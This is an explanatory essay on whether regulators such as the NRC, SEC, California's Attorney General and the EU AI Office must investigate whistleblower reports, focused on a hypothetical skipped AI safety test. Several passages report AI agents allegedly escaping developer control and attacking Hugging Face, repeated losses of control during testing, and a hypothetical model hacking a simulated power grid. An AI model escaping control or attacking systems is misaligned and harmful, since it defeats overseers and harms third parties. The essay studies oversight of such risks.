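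In April 2026, the NRC announced that it would move allegations staff out of the Office of Enforcement and divide them between the office for nuclear materials and a new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. The agency said it was making the change to speed up decisions and connect licensing and inspection more closely, in line with a 2024 law and an executive order on nuclear reform (NRC's *Changes Ahead*). It acknowledged that it might lose some of the efficiency of a central office, but expected strong oversight to keep the handling of cases consistent (NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*). The reorganisation was complete by 18 September, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026). The letter questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effects of its reforms on safety and independent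 oversight.

The investigators' new position may matter more than that of the allegations staff. The Office of Investigations used to be separate, and the 2024 directive lets its disagreements with other offices, such as whether an investigation is needed, go to officials senior to both. The investigators are now a division under the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, who also supervises the regional reactor inspectors. About 70% of the investigators' work concerns reactors. One director over both groups may settle disputes sooner, but that director also has an interest in how the inspection programme looks.

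The NRC is also reducing routine inspections. In February 2026, its staff proposed changes that could cut direct inspection hours at power plants by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The Commission then approved significant revisions to the reactor oversight process and told staff to prepare regional inspectors to do licensing work as well, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

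A review board can still order an inspection for a particular allegation, so the technician's concern could still be examined despite these cuts. But the cuts could weaken the check on the operator's answer. One way staff may verify an answer is to look at recent inspection results, and the NRC expects its inspectors to document fewer minor findings.

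## When an agency may decline to investigate

The technician probably could not get a court to order an investigation if NRC staff ignored his report about the generator, because the agency's allegation process rests on an internal directive. American judges allow federal agencies wide *enforcement discretion*, the legal freedom to choose which possible violations they pursue. Congress can narrow that freedom by statute and has done so for some kinds of report.

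### Why courts rarely order an investigation

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to put warnings on the drugs, seize them from prisons and recommend prosecutions. They argued that nobody had tested the drugs for executions and that untrained staff would probably administer them, so death might be slow and painful. The FDA's commissioner refused. He doubted that the agency had jurisdiction, and added that it generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

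An appeals court ruled for the prisoners, but all nine justices voted to reverse. Eight of them held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. They thought agencies were much better placed than judges to decide whether a violation occurred, whether staff would do more good on another case, whether the agency would win, and whether it has the resources to act at all. They also reasoned that an agency that declines to act is not using its power to restrict anyone's liberty or property, and they compared its choice to a prosecutor's decision not to charge a suspect.

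The presumption covers refusals to investigate as well as refusals to sue. It later protected the NRC too, when an appeals court dismissed a challenge to the agency's refusal to take enforcement action, according to a Justice Department brief. The court found that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the NRC's regulations provided sufficient standards for judging the refusal.

An agency's own promises to investigate may not help a whistleblower either. The prisoners relied on a policy statement in which the FDA described itself as "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. The justices gave it no weight, partly because the FDA had attached it to a rule it never adopted. They left open whether a properly adopted rule could give a court a standard for reviewing an agency's refusal.

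### When a court can step in

Litigants can overcome the presumption "where the substantive statute has provided guidelines for the agency to follow". The justices' example was *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), in which a union member asked the Secretary of Labor to challenge a union election. The statute provided that the Secretary "shall investigate such complaint" and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue, so a court could review his refusal to sue. The FDA's statute, by contrast, only "authorized" it to investigate.

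The justices also declined to decide whether courts can review an agency's refusal to act when the agency refuses solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction, or when it adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win, but only because it had given a good reason, namely that other problems were more pressing. He objected that the new presumption would equally protect an agency that had "simply ignored the request". He wrote that discretion can be "a veil for laziness, corruption, incompetency, lack of will ...". He also rejected the comparison with prosecutors, because a prosecutor usually deals with a crime that has already happened, while someone who asks a regulator to make a nuclear plant safe is trying to prevent an injury. Most reports about dangerous AI models would also be attempts to prevent an injury.

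Marshall cited historians who thought that prosecutors' discretion had developed largely because private citizens could prosecute cases themselves. But nobody else can sue for SB 53's civil penalties if California's Attorney General declines to.

The US Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) further limited lawsuits over inaction. Environmental groups had sued the Bureau of Land Management for failing to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. Federal law lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The justices unanimously held that this power extends only to a discrete action that the law requires. The bureau had a binding duty to keep the land suitable for preservation as wilderness, but it could choose how, and a court could not make that choice for it.

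To show what a court could do, the justices described a statute that required the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain rules within six months. If the commission missed the deadline, a judge could order it to issue the rules promptly but could not dictate their content. By the same logic, a court could enforce a duty to decide on a whistleblower report within 45 days, but could not order the agency to decide in the whistleblower's favour. A court could do almost nothing to enforce a general duty to take reports seriously.

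The whistleblower must also have standing, a personal stake in the outcome that a court recognises. *Law Enforcement as Political Question*, a 2025 law review article, describes the limits on standing to challenge government inaction as severe. The article also finds it unclear whether judges decline to intervene because the executive's power over enforcement is absolute or for some narrower reason. An absolute power would be harder for Congress to limit.

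Both decisions interpret federal law, so they apply to the SEC and the NRC but not to California's Attorney General. The engineer in San Francisco would face a similar obstacle, however, because the writ that California courts use against officials generally does not apply to discretionary choices.

### Statutes that require a response

Section 1213 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code gives federal employees a much firmer right to a response. They can report to the Special Counsel, who heads an independent federal office. The section covers violations of law and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so an employee doesn't have to identify a broken rule.

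The Special Counsel must determine within 45 days whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information discloses such a problem. If there is, the Special Counsel must send the information to the head of the agency concerned and require an investigation and a written report within 60 days, unless the Special Counsel agrees in writing to a longer period. The agency head must sign the report, which must describe how the agency investigated, summarise the evidence, list apparent violations and set out any action taken or planned.

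The whistleblower normally receives a copy of the agency's report and has 15 days to comment. The Special Counsel then decides whether the findings "appear reasonable" and sends the report, with the comments, to the President and the responsible committees of Congress. If the agency never delivers a report, the Special Counsel must tell the President and the committees. If the Special Counsel does not find a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing and does not pass the information on, the Special Counsel must give the whistleblower the reasons and the names of other offices to try.

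The Special Counsel process is the most complete one in American law that an AI statute could copy, but it has a large weakness because the agency that the employee complained about investigates itself. An AI version might similarly have the developer investigate the skipped test, as the NRC often asks a plant's operator to investigate concerns about the plant. The deadline has also proved hard to keep short. In 2017, Congress tripled the time allowed for the Special Counsel's first decision, from 15 days to 45.

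When a federal employee complains of retaliation, section 1214 requires the Special Counsel to send her the proposed findings and legal conclusions at least ten days before ending an investigation. She may comment on them, so she can correct a factual mistake before the case closes.

Workplace safety law covers private companies. Section 8(f) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, reproduced in OSHA's *Inspections, Investigations, and Recordkeeping*, lets employees request an inspection if they believe that a violation of a safety standard threatens physical harm or that an imminent danger exists. They must sign a written notice that gives their grounds "with reasonable particularity", but they can ask the government to keep their names from the employer. If the Secretary of Labor finds "reasonable grounds" for their belief, he must make a special inspection "as soon as practicable".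 If he finds no such grounds, he must tell the employees in writing.

Employees can also report violations before or during an inspection. If the inspector then declines to issue a citation, the employees can ask for an informal review, and the agency must give them written reasons for its final decision.

The Secretary still controls the first step, because he does not have to inspect unless he finds reasonable grounds. Federal mine-safety law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, does not require that finding. After a miner gives notice, "a special inspection shall be made as soon as possible". This requirement is more practical for mines than for most workplaces, because inspectors must already visit every mine at least twice a year.

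The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the federal government, contains a broader duty. Under section 3730(a), the US Attorney General "diligently shall investigate a violation" of the act, but "may" sue. The duty to investigate has no deadline and, unlike the duty in the union case, is not tied to a particular person's complaint, so a judge who followed *Norton* would have trouble enforcing it.

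The False Claims Act puts more pressure on officials by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf. She files her complaint under seal and gives the Justice Department her evidence. The government then has 60 days, which judges can extend, to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, she can usually continue alone and may receive 25% to 30% of any recovery. An engineer at an AI company could use this route only if the company had defrauded the government, for instance by claiming payment under a federal contract after falsely certifying that it had run a cyberattack test.

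### Britain's prescribed persons

British law protects workers who report to "prescribed persons", most of them regulators, but it imposes no general duty on those bodies to investigate. The government's April 2026 guidance for them, *Whistleblowing*, says that they "may have investigatory and regulatory functions" on which they can act. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, similarly says in its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* that it accepts disclosures and "may act on this information".

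Most prescribed persons must publish an annual report that includes the number of disclosures on which they decided to take further action. According to the guidance, the report should show that they gave every disclosure "reasonable consideration". A regulator that did not read the disclosures it received would find it difficult to show this honestly, but an individual worker could not use the report to find out what happened to her own disclosure.

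A British worker can report a danger to health and safety even if the danger breaks no law. If the prescribed person does nothing, she may also be protected when she takes substantially the same information to the press. She must reasonably believe the information is true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably in the circumstances. Unlike the EU's Article 15, the British rule does not require her to wait three or six months first.

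The British government opened a consultation on whistleblowing law and options for reforming it on 12 October and will accept responses until 8 January 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). The Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, an earlier study by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, used evidence from late 2023. Among other changes, it suggested requiring prescribed persons to investigate concerns in line with proven good practice, according to Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing government backed research questions effectiveness of current whistleblowing framework*. In February 2026, a minister's written answer still said only that many prescribed persons "can investigate", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*.

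Campaigners have pushed harder for a duty to investigate on employers than for one on regulators. By September 2025 the House of Lords had added an employer duty to the Employment Rights Bill, according to Public Concern at Work's *Letter to journalists* (2025). That amendment would have required companies to investigate their own employees' concerns, but would not have required regulators to act.

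The FCA's conduct has attracted more attention since the death of a whistleblower who had dealt with it. A group of MPs called for an independent investigation of how it handles whistleblowers (Law360's *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked*). In November 2026 the FCA set out the scope of a review of its dealings with the whistleblower. The review will examine whether the FCA followed required standards and its internal procedures (Law360's *FCA Sets Scope Of Review Into Its Treatment Of Whistleblower*). Such a review can find that staff broke the rules, but it is less likely to help if the rules require too little.

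### The argument for leaving agencies free to choose

Investigations take a lot of staff time. If each took one investigator two weeks, the SEC would need more than a thousand investigators working for a year to cover the roughly 27,000 whistleblower tips it received in fiscal year 2025. Many of those tips would not be worth the time, since two people sent almost half of them.

The number of weak reports may also grow. British workers have recently brought many more whistleblowing claims in employment tribunals. *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) quotes experts who disagree about whether the cause is better reporting channels, bad management or AI that makes complaints quicker to write. People can use the same software to write reports to regulators, which are separate from tribunal claims.

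These are good arguments against investigating every report, but neither section 1213 nor the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires agencies to do so. Both let officials reject a report that fails an initial test. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive similarly allows countries to let authorities close minor or repetitive reports. The workload also depends on the agency. If covered employees sent California's Attorney General 50 reports a year, investigating all of them at two weeks each would take about two people. SB 53 applies to so few companies that even 50 may be too high.

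Agencies have a better argument for declining to investigate when a report is probably true but another case matters more. Suppose the Attorney General has evidence that a second developer concealed an incident in which people died. He might reasonably assign all his investigators to that case and not investigate the skipped test. A rule that forced him to divide them could make the public less safe. But requiring him to explain his choice in a sentence or two would not take an investigator off the more important case.

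### The argument for requiring them to act

Whistleblowers often can't tell whether an agency carefully decided not to investigate or never read their report. The British study found that organisations' responses to concerns often depended on their resources and willingness to investigate, according to BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*. A legal duty would at least make neglect a breach. Defenders of discretion can reply that an auditor could find neglected reports by sampling files, without giving every whistleblower a legal right. That would be cheaper, but the audit might take place a year after the company had replaced the AI model in question.

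A second worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials who want to avoid embarrassing a developer can choose other cases without explaining why. Requiring them to investigate would do little to prevent this, because they could interview one manager, accept his explanation and clear the company, which could then cite the result whenever anyone else complained. Independent investigators or outside scrutiny of the file would be better safeguards.

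The fairness argument is that the engineer has risked her career, so somebody should at least check her report. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, wrote in its *Duty to Investigate Open Letter* (2025) that 40% of callers to its advice line in 2024 said they had been ignored. Protect was arguing for a duty on employers, but a person who then goes to a regulator has usually taken a greater risk.

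A whistleblower's courage does not make her evidence stronger, and an investigation could put her in more danger. If investigators cannot ask for a company's test calendar without exposing her, she might prefer that they close the file, which a strict duty to investigate would not allow.

The argument that agencies should investigate every report is weak, especially for an agency like the SEC. They have much better reason to decide whether to investigate each one, because deciding takes far less work and still shows that somebody read the report.

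### Four lesser duties, tested on two reports

Legislators can require an agency to assess a report, decide by a deadline whether to investigate, give reasons, or let someone review a refusal. These duties work differently for the engineer's report than for one from a colleague who has found no violation. Suppose the colleague ran the cyberattack test on another model, which broke into a simulated power grid without help. The company's framework still allows the model's release, and no law forbids it.

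| Duty on the agency | The skipped test | The lawful but dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the report | An official can compare the calendar with the framework | The official may stop after finding no violation |
| Decide by a date | The engineer learns whether to try another agency | A short deadline may encourage a quick refusal |
| Give reasons | She can answer a claim that the test was unimportant | "No law applies" may be true and leave him nothing to answer |
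| Allow review | A second official can check the same documents | The reviewer cannot create a missing power |

All four duties suit the engineer's report reasonably well, because the framework provides a standard for judging it. A date would probably help her most and is also the easiest of the four for a court to enforce.

What happens to her colleague's report depends on what the statute tells officials to look for. If they must ask only whether the company broke the law, they can assess his report properly, decide on time, give an accurate reason and still do nothing about the power grid. Section 1213 and the workplace safety act avoid this by covering dangers as well as violations. SB 53 already uses similar language to define whom it protects, so the legislature could apply the same test to the Attorney General's decision.

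The official would also need a longer deadline, or at least a process that allows a quick first decision followed by a technical review. It may take weeks to find someone who can judge whether success in a simulated grid means much for a real one, so a 45-day limit for the whole job could push a cautious official towards refusing. However, a model about to be released may need attention within days.

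The California Attorney General's reasons for declining to investigate matter mainly if they reach someone with more power than his office. The Special Counsel must send agencies' reports to the President and Congress. If the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a confidential summary whenever he turned away a credible warning because no law applied, lawmakers would learn about gaps in the law. SB 53 allows him to pass such reports on but does not require it. Federal agencies must already briefly explain their denials of some written requests. Marshall thought this rule might have covered the prisoners' petition, but it is too uncertain for a whistleblower to rely on.

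An internal reviewer could still help the colleague by finding a power that the first official missed or another agency that can act. At the federal level, he might also have a slightly better chance in court than the engineer. *Heckler* plainly protects an agency that declines her report because it has more important cases, but it left open whether judges can review a refusal based only on the agency's belief that it lacks jurisdiction. He will still lose if the agency is right that it lacks jurisdiction.

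## Investigating a report about a frontier AI model

Suppose an official in the California Attorney General's office opens an investigation into the engineer's report. A nuclear inspector who doubts an operator's account can walk over to the generator, but the engineer's evidence is inside her employer's computer systems, and the employer controls access to nearly all of it.

### The first interview

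The investigator should use the first interview to list the records needed to check the engineer's claim. The engineer can give the model's internal name, which may differ from its public name. A request that used only the public name might miss everything from March. She can also explain which system schedules tests, where the results go and who approved the model for staff use.

The investigator also has to separate what the whistleblower saw from what she inferred. She saw an empty slot in the calendar and a manager's message that the test could wait, and inferred that nobody ran the test later or somewhere else. Someone who has run model evaluations should take part in the interview, because a lawyer might not think to ask whether another team had tested a nearly identical version, which the company may well offer as its defence.

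The evidence an investigator needs depends on what the insider alleges.

| Allegation | Evidence that would test it | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test | Records of all test runs, including cancelled ones, and the date staff first got the model | Another team ran the test under a different name |
| The company hid a bad result | The model's raw answers, the scores, and drafts of the published safety report | A fault in the test produced the score |
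| The model has a dangerous ability | The model itself, with the tools and settings the insider used | The tester gave it hints or an unrealistically easy target |
| The company lost control of a model | Network logs, security alerts and the victims' own records | A member of staff told the model to do it |

Investigators could settle the engineer's allegation from records alone. To check her colleague's account of watching a model break into a simulated power grid, they would need the model itself.

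### Preserving the evidence

Companies routinely delete old logs and messages, so the investigator should write to the developer early and tell it to stop deleting them. Since the letter also alerts the managers who skipped the test, the investigator should first collect the documents the engineer already holds.

The letter should cover a copy of the model as it was in March. Developers often keep training a model after staff start using it, so a test of the November version would not show what the March version could do. Testing the public version could also mislead investigators. The California Department of Justice alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that the company puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training.

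Logs matter most when a company may have lost control of a model. The department alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and that the company ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Investigators can compare OpenAI's logs with Hugging Face's. They can't make a similar comparison for the test that the engineer's company did not run, because nobody outside that company has records of it.

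According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the EU's AI Office prefers to start assessing compliance with "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. A dialogue may quickly clear up an honest misunderstanding. But if an insider alleges that managers are hiding something, a dialogue would alert them without requiring them to hand anything over, so the office would do better to start with a formal request.

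### Demanding documents

California's Attorney General can serve an investigative subpoena before he files a lawsuit. If the company withholds documents, he has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, or sue and seek the documents through pretrial discovery.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI about seven weeks after serving it with a subpoena in late September. By then, according to the complaint, the company had admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Investigators need the records behind such a number for it to be useful. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

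The AI Office can put more pressure on a company to answer properly. It can request information and documents, and a provider that ignores a request or supplies inaccurate information risks a fine for that alone, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The office does not need a judge's permission to demand the documents, though the provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

The maximum fines also differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that broke it several times could owe millions, depending on how serious the violations were and how long they lasted (Fortune (2026)). If a Californian court treated the skipped test as one violation, a company with $20 billion in revenue would owe at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

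Before relying on the EU's powers, the investigator has to check when the company first placed the model on the European market. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The engineer's model is newer, but the company had given it only to its own programmers, and it is unclear how far the AI Act covers internal use.

### Testing the model

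Records can prove that the company broke its promise, but someone would have to run the missing test to find out how dangerous the model was.

The AI Office can require a provider to give it access to a model, and under Article 92 of the AI Act it can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. SB 53 does not expressly give the Attorney General the right to test models. He could ask for access during a lawsuit, but the company would probably object that this would endanger its trade secrets and security, and a judge would have to decide.

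A fair test uses the right version of the model with the same tools, settings and computing budget that staff had. It also needs enough attempts. Suppose the model breaks into a simulated network once in every fifty tries. A tester who ran it ten times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that the model was harmless even though a criminal could let it try thousands of times.

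The investigators must also choose where to run the test. If they use the company's computers, they avoid moving a valuable model, but they depend on staff who work for the company under investigation. If they use their own, they must protect the model from theft and keep it from escaping. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to contain models it knew to be dangerous when it tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. A state agency with far less experience could make the same mistake.

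### Ordering a company to stop

If the test suggests that serious harm is near, the AI Office can require the provider to correct the problem or reduce the risk. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider risks a fine if it refuses. But taking a model off the market might not stop a company's own programmers from using it, and they are the only people using the engineer's model.

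In California, an urgent order has to come from a court. SB 53's enforcement provision lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty, but that does not stop a model. To get an injunction, he has to rely on other law, as Bonta did when he sued four months after the attack to make OpenAI stop its risky activities. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, but the lawyers would need a witness to explain to a judge why an AI model's test score means people are in danger.

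### What the Office of Emergency Services and federal agencies can compel

The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and risk summaries, so it may already have useful evidence. In the engineer's case, the Attorney General's staff should find out whether the company's summary for the spring mentioned a model that had missed its cyberattack test.

But LawAI points out that the office has little clear power to go further if the summary looks wrong. The office might persuade a cooperative company to pause a model, but it would have to turn to the Attorney General if the company refused.

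Federal agencies can demand evidence within their own fields. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, and the SEC can do so when it investigates possible securities fraud. Federal prosecutors can get a search warrant if they show a judge probable cause that a crime has occurred. None of these powers covers a skipped safety test unless the company also deceived someone or broke a criminal law.

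The federal government has asked AI companies to regulate themselves. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that developers are starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Donald Trump laid out. A breach of a voluntary framework does not by itself give an agency a reason to issue a subpoena.

### A dangerous model that breaks no law

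The gap that LawAI identifies would affect a report like the colleague's, about a model that may cause a catastrophe even though the company has followed every rule. If an investigator can't say what violation she is investigating, the company can refuse her requests and may well win in court.

California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is consistent with the act, which counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now says California should have adopted his earlier, broader bill.

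Bonta sued anyway. The title page of his complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which lets officials ask a court to end conduct that endangers the public. It does not cite SB 53. The Attorney General can therefore sometimes act where SB 53 sets no rule, so the gap is narrower than LawAI's analysis suggests. But no court has yet accepted Bonta's argument, and his case concerns a real attack. It would be much harder to convince a judge that a model is a public nuisance because it broke into a simulated power grid.

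The Attorney General would do better to compare the colleague's evidence with the company's public statements. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If the company told the public that the model posed little danger to infrastructure, his test results could still show a violation. If it published the results honestly and released the model, the Attorney General would be left with something like the nuisance argument.

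The gap is smaller in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks. If a company knowingly released a model that could disable a power grid, and did little to reduce the risk, it would probably be violating the AI Act. The AI Office would have a violation to investigate, although experts might take months to agree on how much protection was enough.

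California may be moving in the same direction. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards limited a model's capabilities before release, the colleague could report that the company had exceeded the limit.

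### Who can interpret the evidence

A small agency may obtain thousands of pages of test results that nobody on its staff can interpret. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers below Bonta's name. They may not work on the case full time, but one large case could take up most of the eight positions the department requested for all its work under SB 53.

The Office of Emergency Services has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 while at the University of Oxford. Two other contributors to the report have since joined AI developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", but the state is competing for a small group of specialists with AI companies, which can usually pay more.

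The AI Office is better equipped. It has its own evaluation unit, can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. Its part-time members can advise on many kinds of risk, but they cannot replace staff who spend weeks reading one company's logs.

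Agencies could also borrow people from government institutes that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their staff could help an investigator design a test or judge a company's results. The institutes would be less willing to hand over what a developer had shown them in confidence, since other developers might then stop cooperating.

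Private evaluators have a similar problem. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, to examine the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Such a report can save an agency months of work, but METR needed OpenAI's permission for access, and a company can exclude an evaluator that later helps the state. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for reporting a danger or taking part in a government investigation. An agency would be safer hiring its own evaluators and using its legal powers to get them access.

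### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR's work also depended on OpenAI employees who could explain the company's systems. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

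OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter published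 on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and said they feared the company might use their dismissal to justify limiting METR's access.

OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Neither Forlini nor Chan says that any of the three reported to a public agency. The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety oversight groups before the public read it, and the dispute with Korbak concerned an outside evaluator. This difference matters for other employees because SB 53 does not clearly protect someone who tells only an evaluator such as METR, even one the company hired to look for problems.

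### Whether insiders prompted any inquiry in 2026

Bonta's investigation was already under way when the dismissals became public. The California Department of Justice linked the investigation to the Hugging Face incident and to its wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey state law. At the end of September, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

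Other officials reacted to the attack. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball mentions reports from late September that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Those reports also came before news of the dismissals.

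The clearest official response to the dismissals came from twenty House Democrats. They wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Altman had no legal duty to answer, because individual members of Congress, unlike committees, cannot issue subpoenas.

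Complaints from outsiders have not produced a visible investigation either. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model. The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the group said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Outsiders can notice a missing publication, but they would have no way to see the engineer's skipped test.

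In their complaint, Bonta's lawyers quote a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A confidential report may also have helped to start or steer one of these inquiries, but the public might not know, because investigators have good reason not to reveal a source inside the company.

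## Protecting the whistleblower's identity during an investigation

A report is *anonymous* if the agency does not know who sent it, and *confidential* if the agency knows but keeps the name from others, above all the whistleblower's employer. The agency cannot leak an anonymous whistleblower's name, but a confidential whistleblower depends on everyone who handles the file to keep the name secret.

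### What an agency can do without a name

The NRC gives a concern the same type of review whether or not the worker leaves a name, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program*. The agency prefers to have a name so that staff can ask for missing details and report their findings to the worker. If an anonymous technician writes that "the generator test" never happened at a plant with four generators, the inspector can't ask which one he meant. Staff then record their conclusions in a memorandum to the file instead of sending the technician a closure letter.

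Callers may be less anonymous than they think, because many telephones at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) display the caller's number. The NRC tells staff to record the number, tell the caller they have it, and ask whether they may use it if public safety requires. A caller who still refuses to give a name can call back later for updates. Staff should then ask for proof that this is the same person, for example an agreed code phrase.

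The AI Office can question an anonymous whistleblower through its secure inbox, but only if the whistleblower keeps logging in to answer. If they log in at work, their employer's network records may show the visit. The SEC can send questions through the lawyer who filed the anonymous tip, but the whistleblower must reveal their identity to the agency before it pays them an award.

An anonymous whistleblower whose employer later identifies and punishes him can still qualify for protection under Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). To use that protection in court, he must establish that he made the report. The engineer's colleague in Berlin should therefore keep the access details for his inbox, but not on his work laptop.

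### Article 16 and its exceptions

Article 16 of the Directive requires national authorities to keep a whistleblower's identity from everyone except the staff authorised to receive or follow up on reports, unless he explicitly consents. The rule also covers any other information from which somebody could directly or indirectly deduce who he is. For example, an official would break the rule by telling the company that the report came from "a tester in Berlin" if the company had only one tester there. If a report reaches the wrong official, that official may not disclose any identifying information and must promptly forward the report unaltered.

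An authority may reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent only if EU or national law requires it to in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings, and only if the disclosure is necessary and proportionate. One permitted purpose is to protect the rights of the accused, and Article 22 entitles accused people and companies to see their file. A company facing a fine might argue that it cannot answer an accusation without knowing who made it. That argument is weak if documents prove the case, because an empty slot in the test calendar is the same evidence whoever copied the page. It is much stronger if the case depends on one person's memory of a conversation.

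The authority must warn the whistleblower before it discloses his identity and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would jeopardise the investigation or proceedings. The warning gives him time to find a lawyer, but he cannot veto the disclosure.

Like the deadlines in Article 11, these duties apply to the member states, so the AI Office's promise to get consent before sharing a name is voluntary. The office must still follow the EU's data-protection rules for its own institutions when it shares personal information.

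### How the SEC and the NRC protect names

Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act generally prohibits the SEC from disclosing information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity until it has to give that information to a defendant in a public proceeding. The SEC may share the information with certain other authorities, such as the Justice Department, which must also keep it confidential.

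People who send the SEC an ordinary complaint have less protection than whistleblowers. The SEC warns them that it may give their information to other American agencies and to foreign authorities. If they want help in a dispute with their broker, the SEC will probably have to tell the broker who they are.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects a worker's identity through an internal rule and many office routines. Staff file each allegation under a number and, where practical, remove the worker's name from documents before sharing them with colleagues. Only people who need the name to evaluate the concern should receive it. Inspectors do not learn who made an open allegation unless they are working on the case. If an operator asks whether a worker went to the NRC, staff neither confirm nor deny it.

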